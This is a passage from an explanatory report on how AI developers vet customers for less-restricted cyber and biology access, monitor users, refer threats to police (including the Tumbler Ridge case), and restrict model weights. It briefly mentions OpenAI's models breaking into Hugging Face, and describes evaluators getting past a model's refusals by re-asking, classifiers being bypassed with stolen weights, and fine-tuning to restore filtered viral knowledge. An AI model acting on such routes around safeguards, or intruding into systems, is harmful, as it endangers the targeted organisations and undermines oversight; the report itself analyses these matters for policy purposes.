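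The safeguards depend on the model as well as the customer. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its flagship Astra model for Blue customers and reduces them only for Red customers. A Blue customer who wants fewer refusals has to use another model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

A company first fills in a form about its organisation, security capabilities and intended work. Persona then emails the company to carry out the business check, and OpenAI separately reviews its eligibility and suitability. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that the decision specifies which tier the company may use, and that approval for Blue doesn't imply approval for Red. Access stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects, and someone using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a ChatGPT account must also turn it on before making a request. Red customers must enforce single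 sign-on, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is signing in, before they can start the identity check. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. The key makes it much harder to steal a vetted account, the risk Litan saw in checking people only once, but it doesn't show OpenAI what the owner intends. With this protection, someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

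When deciding whether to grant access, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor has little to do with danger, which suggests that OpenAI is partly choosing where access would do the most good. If so, it could turn away a harmless applicant with little to offer.

Even for approved customers, a safety system can stop a request or pass it to another model, and the model itself can refuse. Customers may use Daybreak only for their own authorised security work, and OpenAI forbids them to resell it or build it into a product. Access doesn't exempt them from data retention, so they have to arrange an exemption separately. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

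OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, a Lithuanian application page, gives the terms for participants in English under the programme's earlier name, and the wording may have changed since. A false or misleading answer on the form is a material breach, one serious enough to justify ending a contract. So is failing to tell OpenAI in writing that an answer is no longer true. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, at its sole discretion, whenever it thinks this necessary for safety, security or its business. A customer who breaks the terms must also cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties as a result, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

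If the firm in the earlier example applied to test banks and then started probing hospitals, OpenAI wouldn't have to prove that it meant harm, because giving a false answer or failing to update it would be a breach. These terms should work well on companies with assets and a reputation. They would do little to deter Marek, who has no reason to fear a lawsuit if he expects to poison a city.

### When the vetting goes wrong

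Both companies have acknowledged mistakes. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic's guidance for the earlier, single-level programme, said the company expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake, and it offered an appeal form.

A technical fault in OpenAI's verification process led the company to remove Blue access from some individual accounts. OpenAI apologised, called it its own error and told the people affected to reapply. But it would judge them by its current requirements and didn't guarantee they would regain access.

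Several people describe access problems in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), an August thread on OpenAI's forum. One had used Blue for more than a month before losing it without warning. Support staff confirmed the fault and advised reapplying, but the system then rejected the user as ineligible. The staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user reported exchanging more than 20 messages with an automated assistant without learning the reason.

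Nobody has independently confirmed these accounts, and some of the users may have failed the second check for a good reason. But the accounts are consistent with OpenAI's rule that support staff can't override or explain its decisions. Secrecy makes the checks harder to evade, but it also means that neither a wrongly rejected applicant nor a reviewer who wants to help can tell which fact to correct. A second reviewer with the power to reverse the result could correct wrongful rejections without telling applicants how the check works.

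### Biology and the sellers of DNA

Anthropic's cyber tiers leave its biology safeguards in place, so a power company's red team with access to hacking capabilities gets no more help with pathogens than anyone else.

Developers have made separate arrangements for life scientists. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program, which would give some vetted customers a less restricted version of the model for work such as biodefence. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed versions with reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave the same assurance. In 2025 Google opened its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, to research organisations through a trusted tester programme, but its aim was to evaluate a new tool rather than to lift safeguards for people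 who need that.

Wrongly approving someone is probably more dangerous in biology than in computer security. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every customer, but a vaccine against a new disease takes months at best. In the terms used earlier, H is larger, so a smaller chance of misuse justifies denying access.

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with this problem for longer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to compare requested sequences with those of known dangerous organisms and to check who is buying. If an order raises concern, the company can ask what the DNA is for and confirm that the buyer works at a suitable laboratory.

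Two tests show how vetting by DNA sellers can fail. In 2006 the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name, and the seller posted it to a London flat. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 had supplied them.

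The *Guardian*'s order is good evidence that the seller barely checked its customer, but it involved only one company, before the industry had agreed on common rules. The 2024 test covered far more companies but is weaker evidence about customer checks, because the researchers had disguised the sequences, and a company that sees nothing alarming in an order has little reason to ask more about the buyer. An AI developer that vets people only after a classifier has flagged them would similarly fail to vet anyone whose requests the classifier missed. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem in their cyber programmes by vetting customers before lifting the blocks.

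A DNA synthesis company has some advantages over an AI developer in vetting customers. It sees exactly what the customer has ordered, and it can delay shipping for a week while it makes enquiries. An AI developer that has already lifted its safeguards for a customer answers within seconds, and may learn only afterwards that it should have refused.

### Affiliation as evidence of good purpose

All of these programmes give weight to where an applicant works. An employer has usually checked the person's history, can supervise the work and can dismiss someone who misuses the model. It also has a reputation and money to lose, so the developer can hold it responsible as well as the applicant.

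Affiliation with an approved organisation doesn't show what each employee intends. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before he could stand trial, and some scientists have questioned the evidence. If the FBI was right, his excellent affiliation gave him access to the anthrax. Monitoring individual users inside an approved organisation is the main protection against someone like this.

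Both Anthropic and OpenAI keep individuals out of their more powerful tiers. The value of this rule depends on how many of the dangerous applicants are individuals. Suppose that in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, 10 of them dangerous, 1,008 apply as individuals. If 8 of the 10 dangerous people are among them, excluding individuals lowers the share of dangerous applicants from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500. The rule would be useful, although 1,000 of the 1,008 people it kept out would be harmless. If only one dangerous person had applied as an individual, the rule would exclude 1,007 harmless people and hardly change the share. Neither company's guidance gives figures that show which case is more realistic.

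This vetting makes work harder for independent researchers, many of whom look for flaws in other companies' software and report them for a reward. With Defense Access they can get help confirming that a flaw is real, but Anthropic requires Red Team Access for help writing exploits, and a researcher sometimes needs a working exploit to convince a company that the flaw is serious.

Researchers may be able to get around the rule by registering a company. A security testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single proof in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed vulnerability. A researcher's company that earned such a credit might therefore qualify, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval. The company would add little to what Anthropic knew about the researcher's character. The published discovery would be better evidence, but the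 researcher could have made it without a company.

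## Finding declared intent in use, banning accounts and telling the police

Marek could pass an identity check and, with some luck, get through vetting. After that, the developer would learn of his plan mainly from what he typed. OpenAI has published a good deal about how it looks for dangerous users and responds to them, much of it after a user it had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

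### From a flag to a decision

Software scans the conversation first. OpenAI lists several kinds of automated detection, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known harmful ones. Neither is much use against a sentence nobody has written before. To catch Marek's remark about the water, OpenAI would depend on classifiers and reasoning models, which can take the rest of the conversation into account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says other people can also report a user.

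If the software flags Marek, a trained reviewer reads the message in context and checks his behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act on a breach of the rules or pass the case on. A few cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a fuller investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI's post doesn't list the criteria, which makes them harder to evade but leaves outsiders unable to judge them.

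OpenAI can then choose among several outcomes:

| Outcome | When OpenAI uses it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The reviewer sees little risk or no violation | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Warning | The user may have broken a rule | The user |
| Limited access | The user has broken a rule | The user |
| Ban | The offence is serious enough, as with using ChatGPT to help commit violence | The user |
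| Notice to parents | A teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, or breaks the rules on violence | The parents |
| Referral | The conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |

OpenAI originally sent parents notices about possible self-harm. DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı* reports that the company extended them to violent acts and threats.

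When OpenAI chooses a penalty, it considers the law, how severe the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. Marek's clean record would therefore count in his favour, although someone planning a catastrophe might break the rules only once.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures short of a ban. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) says that if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and may end a chat with someone who is fixated on violence. These measures give a worrying user less help but leave the account open, so OpenAI can still see it.

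A banned user can appeal and add information that the reviewer didn't have. Marek might claim to be writing a novel and attach a chapter. If OpenAI accepts the appeal, it reverses the penalty. But OpenAI says only that it "may" explain its reasons, and a user who doesn't know which message caused the ban will struggle to explain that message. A successful appeal also can't undo a referral to the police, who already have the information.

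Anthropic's process runs in much the same order, from automated flag to reviewer to police, as the Florida diary case showed. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also covers monitoring, but it is a research plan and has no instructions for a reviewer dealing with someone like Marek.

### How many people the companies ban and report

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. If OpenAI had 1.2 billion users, as in the earlier example, that would be about one referral for every six million users.

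We can't tell from the number alone whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few. Two hundred would be too few if reviewers had seen 300 credible threats, and far too many if they had seen 20. It would help to know how many accounts the software flagged, how many of their owners OpenAI banned for violence, and what the police found when they followed up. OpenAI may include some of this in the Community Safety Report it plans to publish in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

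Anthropic's total of 1.45 million bans doesn't separate out threats of violence, and Google DeepMind's plan contains no counts of bans or referrals.

The outcome of one referral is public. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Florida. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in the German newspaper *Bild*, says that a court gave him eight years' probation, banned him from contacting the woman or owning firearms, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the referral allowed a court to impose conditions to protect her, which OpenAI could not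 have done by closing his account.

### Tumbler Ridge

The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of fewer than 2,500 people in northern British Columbia. An automated system had flagged the account. After the staff debate mentioned earlier, OpenAI decided not to tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

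Accounts differ on how many OpenAI employees wanted to contact the police. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. Edelson PC represents people suing OpenAI, and the page advertises for clients. The mother of one injured girl has said that 12 employees argued for a referral. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that the lawsuits refer to two employees who considered the threat credible and recommended a referral.

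Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. It discovered the attacker's second account only after her name became public, and shared that with the police too.

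It is hard to say whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the authorities had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had detained her under the province's Mental Health Act more than once. These encounters hadn't stopped her, and police might have handled a report about her ChatGPT use the same way, or they might have taken it more seriously because they knew her history. Her mother had posted a photo of a cabinet of guns on Facebook in 2024, so officers who visited the house might have found weapons to ask about. The police could have considered what she typed, which was all OpenAI knew, together with the detentions and the guns.

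### The old threshold and the new one

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, said that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June if its current criteria had applied then.

In June 2025 reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning, so a serious user who kept the details to herself could fail to meet the criteria. The main change is that a user can meet the newer criteria without mentioning the target, the means or the timing, if reviewers still see a potential risk of imminent violence. OpenAI also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases.

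O'Leary dates this work to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have relaxed its criteria before the attack. She doesn't mention whether OpenAI reviewed the people it had banned under the stricter criteria. This precaution would take fairly little work, because the company has already identified the accounts and somebody has already read them. OpenAI could start with cases its staff had disagreed about.

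The letter also promised to:

- set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police
- get better at detecting banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous
- check from time to time whether its automated systems flag violence at the right level

Marek's statement that he is going to poison the water gives no date or method, so on its own it probably would not have led to a referral under the old criteria, though it might under the new ones. His request for code to break into a waterworks would make the case for referral much stronger.

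However, both versions focus on imminent violence, which suits a shooting better than a catastrophe. Someone with a rifle can attack the same afternoon, but someone trying to make a pathogen may be a year away from having anything to release, and the police would have their best chance of stopping the project during that year. For catastrophic aims, it would make more sense to require stronger evidence of preparation and less evidence that the attack is close.

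### The apology and the lawsuits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026).

Days later, families of the victims began suing OpenAI and Altman in California. Their lawyers chose California because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and British Columbia's law usually gives relatives nothing for the wrongful death of a child, as CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports. In September, students and staff who had been at the school filed 30 more suits. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation,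 according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The provincial government then sued too. By November there were 41 cases, including one from the local school district.

The claimants say that OpenAI's software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", and that company leaders overruled a safety team that wanted to tell the police. They say the leaders did so out of concern for the company's reputation, and that the decision was made by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Both accounts appear in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). No court has yet ruled on which is correct.

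OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the cases concern the province's law and institutions (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province disagrees, replying that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

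In November OpenAI disputed the substance of the claims, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police, that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with a chatbot, and that product liability law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is a changing online service. It added that Van Rootselaar's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day after that, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

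If true, the last point matters a great deal because it bears on whether anyone could have foreseen this attack, but outsiders can't check it yet. OpenAI wants the full chat history kept under seal, arguing that disclosure could harm the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district say this would hide more than 4,000 pages with over 29,000 messages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. Infobae's report doesn't explain why the two sides' message counts differ so much. OpenAI is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over related records, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

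On 17 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear the argument about where the cases belong. At the same hearing she will consider a request by Dow Jones, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, to unseal the records.

### The therapist's duty to warn

One claimant, whose wife died in the attack, argues that OpenAI had a duty to protect people from its user. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Both sides are referring to a rule that California's courts developed after a killing in 1969.

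A student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. He killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists who conclude, or should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

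Even a therapist might not have been liable for failing to report what Van Rootselaar typed, if OpenAI is right that she never mentioned the school. The rule was designed to protect one named woman, and it may give the least guidance on threats to large numbers of people. Marek, for example, threatens everyone who drinks a city's water, and it isn't clear that a whole city counts as an identifiable victim.

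There are good reasons to ask less of a developer than of a therapist. A therapist has training, knows the patient and can ask what he meant. A developer usually has only a stranger's text, which it has to find among the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. But giving a warning would be easier for a developer in one respect, because therapists have to break confidentiality to warn anyone, whereas OpenAI already tells its users that it may pass their conversations to the police.

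American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* says that the company bans the users involved and makes these reports. The duty is workable partly because an illegal image is itself the offence, and a trained person can usually recognise one. A statement such as "I am going to poison the water" is harder to judge, because it may be an offence, a line of dialogue or a bad joke.

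### Whether companies should tell the police more often

The case for a lower threshold is that a ban alone leaves the person free and with the same intention, and the police can do much more than a developer can. They can visit the person, speak to the family, ask about weapons and arrange psychiatric help. They may also hold other information, as they did in Tumbler Ridge.

The case for a higher threshold is that most people who write such things will never act on them, and a police visit can do them serious harm. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that OpenAI made this argument after the shooting, saying that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. The argument can sound callous next to eight deaths, but in the earlier example, police who followed up every declaration would have visited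 12,000 harmless people to find 60 dangerous ones. Some of those people would have been ill or terrified, and some visits could have gone badly. The Florida woman who used Claude as a diary now faces a criminal charge, whether or not she would ever have hurt anyone.

Frequent referrals could also make people hide violent thoughts from a chatbot that might have persuaded them to seek help, and could swamp the police so that serious reports get less attention.

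OpenAI treats a referral as a graver step than a ban and requires stronger evidence for it. This seems natural, but it doesn't follow automatically from the formula used earlier, under which a developer should act when p is above C / (C + D × H). Suppose that an attack would do 10,000 units of harm. A ban costs a harmless user 1 unit and lowers an attacker's chance of success by 0.001, while a referral costs a harmless user 10 units and lowers that chance by 0.1. The thresholds are then:

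- ban: 1 / (1 + 0.001 × 10,000) = 1 in 11
- referral: 10 / (10 + 0.1 × 10,000) = 1 in 101

With these invented figures, the developer should refer many people whom it shouldn't ban. But if a police visit did 1,000 units of harm to a harmless person, the threshold for a referral would rise to 1 in 2. The disagreement depends largely on how much harm a police visit does and how often it prevents an attack. Both will vary from place to place. A visit from a trained mental health team is very different from an armed raid, and a company with users worldwide will have some in countries where it shouldn't trust the police with any conversation.

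OpenAI could learn something about both from its referrals if the police told it what they had found. It could also make more use of people other than the police. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they might need support. A trusted contact can do less than the police to stop an attack, but notifying one by mistake does much less damage. This would help little with Marek, who could decline to name anyone.

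### What Canada's bill would require

In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), which deals directly with declared intent. If a user expressed an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to break off immediately and then direct the user to a crisis service where they could reach a person. Marek's sentence about the water would trigger these requirements even if he asked for nothing.

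As introduced, the bill doesn't itself require companies to tell the police. Companies would have to give a new regulator their criteria for doing so, "if any", and report how many times they had notified the police, which forces and in what circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Still, these figures would be more useful than OpenAI's single quarterly total, and every chatbot company the bill covers would have to produce them.

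The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a crisis service might include the RCMP, so private conversations could end up with the police. The bill requires companies to direct the user to a service but doesn't require them to send it the conversation. But another clause lets the government add measures by regulation for users who express such intentions, and these could include referrals. Some of the bill's most important effects therefore depend on rules that nobody has written yet. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) similarly complains in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill as a whole leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations.

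The bill passed its second reading on 29 October, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*, and a House of Commons committee is studying it. HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026) reports that the responsible minister, Marc Miller, said on 1 December that he was open to reasonable amendments. The bill still has to pass its remaining stages in the House and then the Senate. Officials said in June that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. On that timetable, the regulator would start work around the end of 2028.

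### When a banned user comes back

OpenAI's figures suggest that Van Rootselaar was without ChatGPT for only part of the time between the ban and the attack. The company closed her first account in June 2025, so the roughly three messages a day it counted from November must have come from another account.

The ban may also have made her harder to watch. Several OpenAI employees had read the worrying history on her first account, but on her second she appeared to be a new customer with a clean record. If she had typed something ambiguous there, a reviewer would have had no reason to connect it with the earlier messages. OpenAI says it considers past violations, but it can do that only if it knows that two accounts belong to the same person.

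OpenAI still had reason to act on the first account, because ChatGPT might otherwise have helped her plan. The company could have blocked the dangerous help and kept the account open, or banned her and told the police, so that somebody was still paying attention to her. By closing the account and telling nobody, OpenAI relied heavily on being able to recognise her if she returned.

To recognise a banned user, a developer compares new accounts with the ones it has closed. It can compare details the person supplied, such as a phone number or payment card, technical traces of the device and connection, and patterns of use. None of these proves that two accounts belong to the same person. If a banned user shares a flat, the flatmate may have the same internet connection and sometimes borrow the same laptop, so a system that banned every partial match would ban the flatmate too. Requiring a closer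 match reduces the number of innocent people banned but lets more banned users return.

The developer can accept a weaker match between a new account and a banned one when the danger is greater. For someone banned for reselling access, it might wait for a close match before acting. For someone banned over a threat to kill, a weak match could be enough for a reviewer to look at the new account, though not to close it. OpenAI's promise to give priority to the "highest risk offenders" is consistent with this approach. The company found Van Rootselaar's second account after learning her name from the news, so something in the account presumably identified her. Its automated system had either not compared that information with the banned account or not found a close enough match.

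### What developers tell one another

A ban at OpenAI doesn't stop Marek from opening an account with Anthropic or Google, unless those companies learn of the ban. Van Rootselaar also used other companies' services. After the attack, YouTube removed a channel associated with her, and the gaming platform Roblox deleted her account. Neither company's public statement mentions an earlier warning from OpenAI.

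Developers share information about organised misuse, partly by publishing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of accounts that the company had banned for promoting a fake think tank, and explained how the operation worked. Another developer could use such a report to look for the same activity on its own service. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has an agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities.

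Reports like these work well against a campaign that runs dozens of accounts in a recognisable way, but much less well against one person who has typed one alarming sentence. To warn Anthropic about Marek, OpenAI would have to share something that identified him, such as his phone number. It could scramble the number first, so that Anthropic would find a match only if it already had the same number on file. This would limit what the companies learned about each other's customers, but it would not correct a mistaken ban by OpenAI.

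The harm from such a mistake would depend on how Anthropic used the warning. If it automatically closed every matching account, someone whose joke was misread on one service could lose access to all of them. If it only had a reviewer look at the account, the reviewer would still catch Marek from his request for the waterworks code, and a harmless user would probably never notice the review.

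## Denying access to weights and to the computing power to run them

Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all recognised Marek and turned him away, he could download an open-weight model and ask it for the waterworks code. To stop him, developers would have to keep capable weights from him, or the companies that rent out computing power would have to refuse to run the model for him.

### How developers hold weights back

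Developers restrict access to weights in roughly four ways.

| Arrangement | What the developer checks | If one copy leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept closed | Its own staff and security, since no customer gets a copy | The thief can run the model unmonitored and train it not to refuse |
| Release on application | The applicant's identity, employer or purpose, with varying care | People who never applied have the same model |
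| Release under a restrictive licence | Usually only that the user accepted the terms | The terms do little against anyone willing to ignore them |
| Release with dangerous data left out | Nothing about the user | Little changes, because the protection is in what the model never learned |

Closed weights are the safest option as long as nobody steals them. A stolen copy could be more dangerous than the public service, because the classifiers that screen requests run separately from the model and a thief could run it without them. Meta used to be the best-known American publisher of open weights, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API.

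Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets publishers require users to request access before downloading a model. Users sign in, agree to share their username and email address with the publisher, and answer any questions the publisher has added, for example about their employer or country. The publisher can review each request or let the site approve them all automatically. Automatic approval gives the publisher a list of downloaders but keeps nobody out, and the effectiveness of manual review depends on how well the publisher checks applicants' claims. The publisher can revoke someone's access later, but this only stops new downloads.

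Restrictions on who can get a model's weights can fail quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but people it had never approved already had the model.

Meta published its later Llama models under a licence. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission. People who live in the European Union and companies based there get no rights to the weights, though they may use products that others build on them. Neither exclusion has much to do with danger. The accompanying use policy forbids weapons work and terrorism, which may restrain a large company whose lawyers read it, but it won't restrain someone who is planning a catastrophe.

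He could also choose a model with looser terms. Epoch AI classifies Google's Gemma 4 as open weights with restricted use, but classifies two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, as unrestricted.

### Models for biology

Developers of biological models have tried several of these methods, sometimes together. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. In November 2024 the company published the code but made researchers apply for the weights, which it grants at its own discretion and only for non-commercial use. The same month, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model that it reported to be about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind had already described AlphaFold 3's method in a scientific paper, so the restriction on its weights could be weakened without a leak.

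In June 2024, the start-up EvolutionaryScale published the weights of the smallest version of its protein model ESM3, after filtering viruses and toxins out of the training data. It kept the larger versions on hosted services.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of its DNA model Evo 2 in February 2025. It had left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, so the model did poorly on them. Black and colleagues later tested whether someone could undo this by training Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viruses it hadn't seen, but it was still weak at the more worrying task of spotting coronavirus variants that escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The missing data was therefore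 an obstacle, but anyone can download viral genomes from public databases, and a better-equipped attacker might get further.

The method may work better for chatbots. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the data they used to train language models. The models still contained little knowledge of the subject after further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text. But they could use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so the filtering gives little protection against an attacker who has already found the right papers.

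### How long a denial lasts

How much a ban from a closed model achieves depends on how far open models lag behind.

Epoch AI measures general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, it estimated that open models lagged behind closed models by an average of three months, and in May 2026 it estimated four. The average gap in May was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain, so the four-month estimate may understate how far behind open models are.

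*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

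AISI then had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI's headline range therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these models might not get as far against a well-protected company.

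Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a newer figure. On 16 October 2026 it put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had found the gap narrowing from its level of six to ten months during most of 2025. Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still well below the strongest closed American models.

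Suppose a closed model can first break into a waterworks in January, and an open model can first do the same in July. If the developer bans Marek in January, he has to wait six months for the open model. A ban in June delays him by one month, and one in August doesn't delay him at all. In the decision rule used earlier, D falls towards zero as July approaches, so a ban delays people longest when it covers the newest models.

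A downloaded model is less convenient for Marek than a chatbot, because he has to find suitable hardware or a company that will run the model. But it doesn't have to cost more. At listed prices, running one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again.

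The delay is useful only if defenders use it. For software they often can, by finding and fixing flaws before attackers have an equally good model, though they have to deliver the fixes quickly. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. The delay is less useful in biology, where defences take longer to develop. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests, so they don't show that open models are six months behind on pathogens.

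ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that restrictions have moved frontier AI development elsewhere without reducing attacks. American companies reserve their best hacking models for a few hundred approved organisations, but no one can predict who will be attacked next when choosing them. Chinese laboratories now lead in open weights, although they might have published their models regardless of what American companies did.

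Defenders' need for good models is a stronger point. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into the company in July 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both may be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can set up an open model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

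### The attacks on South Korean banks

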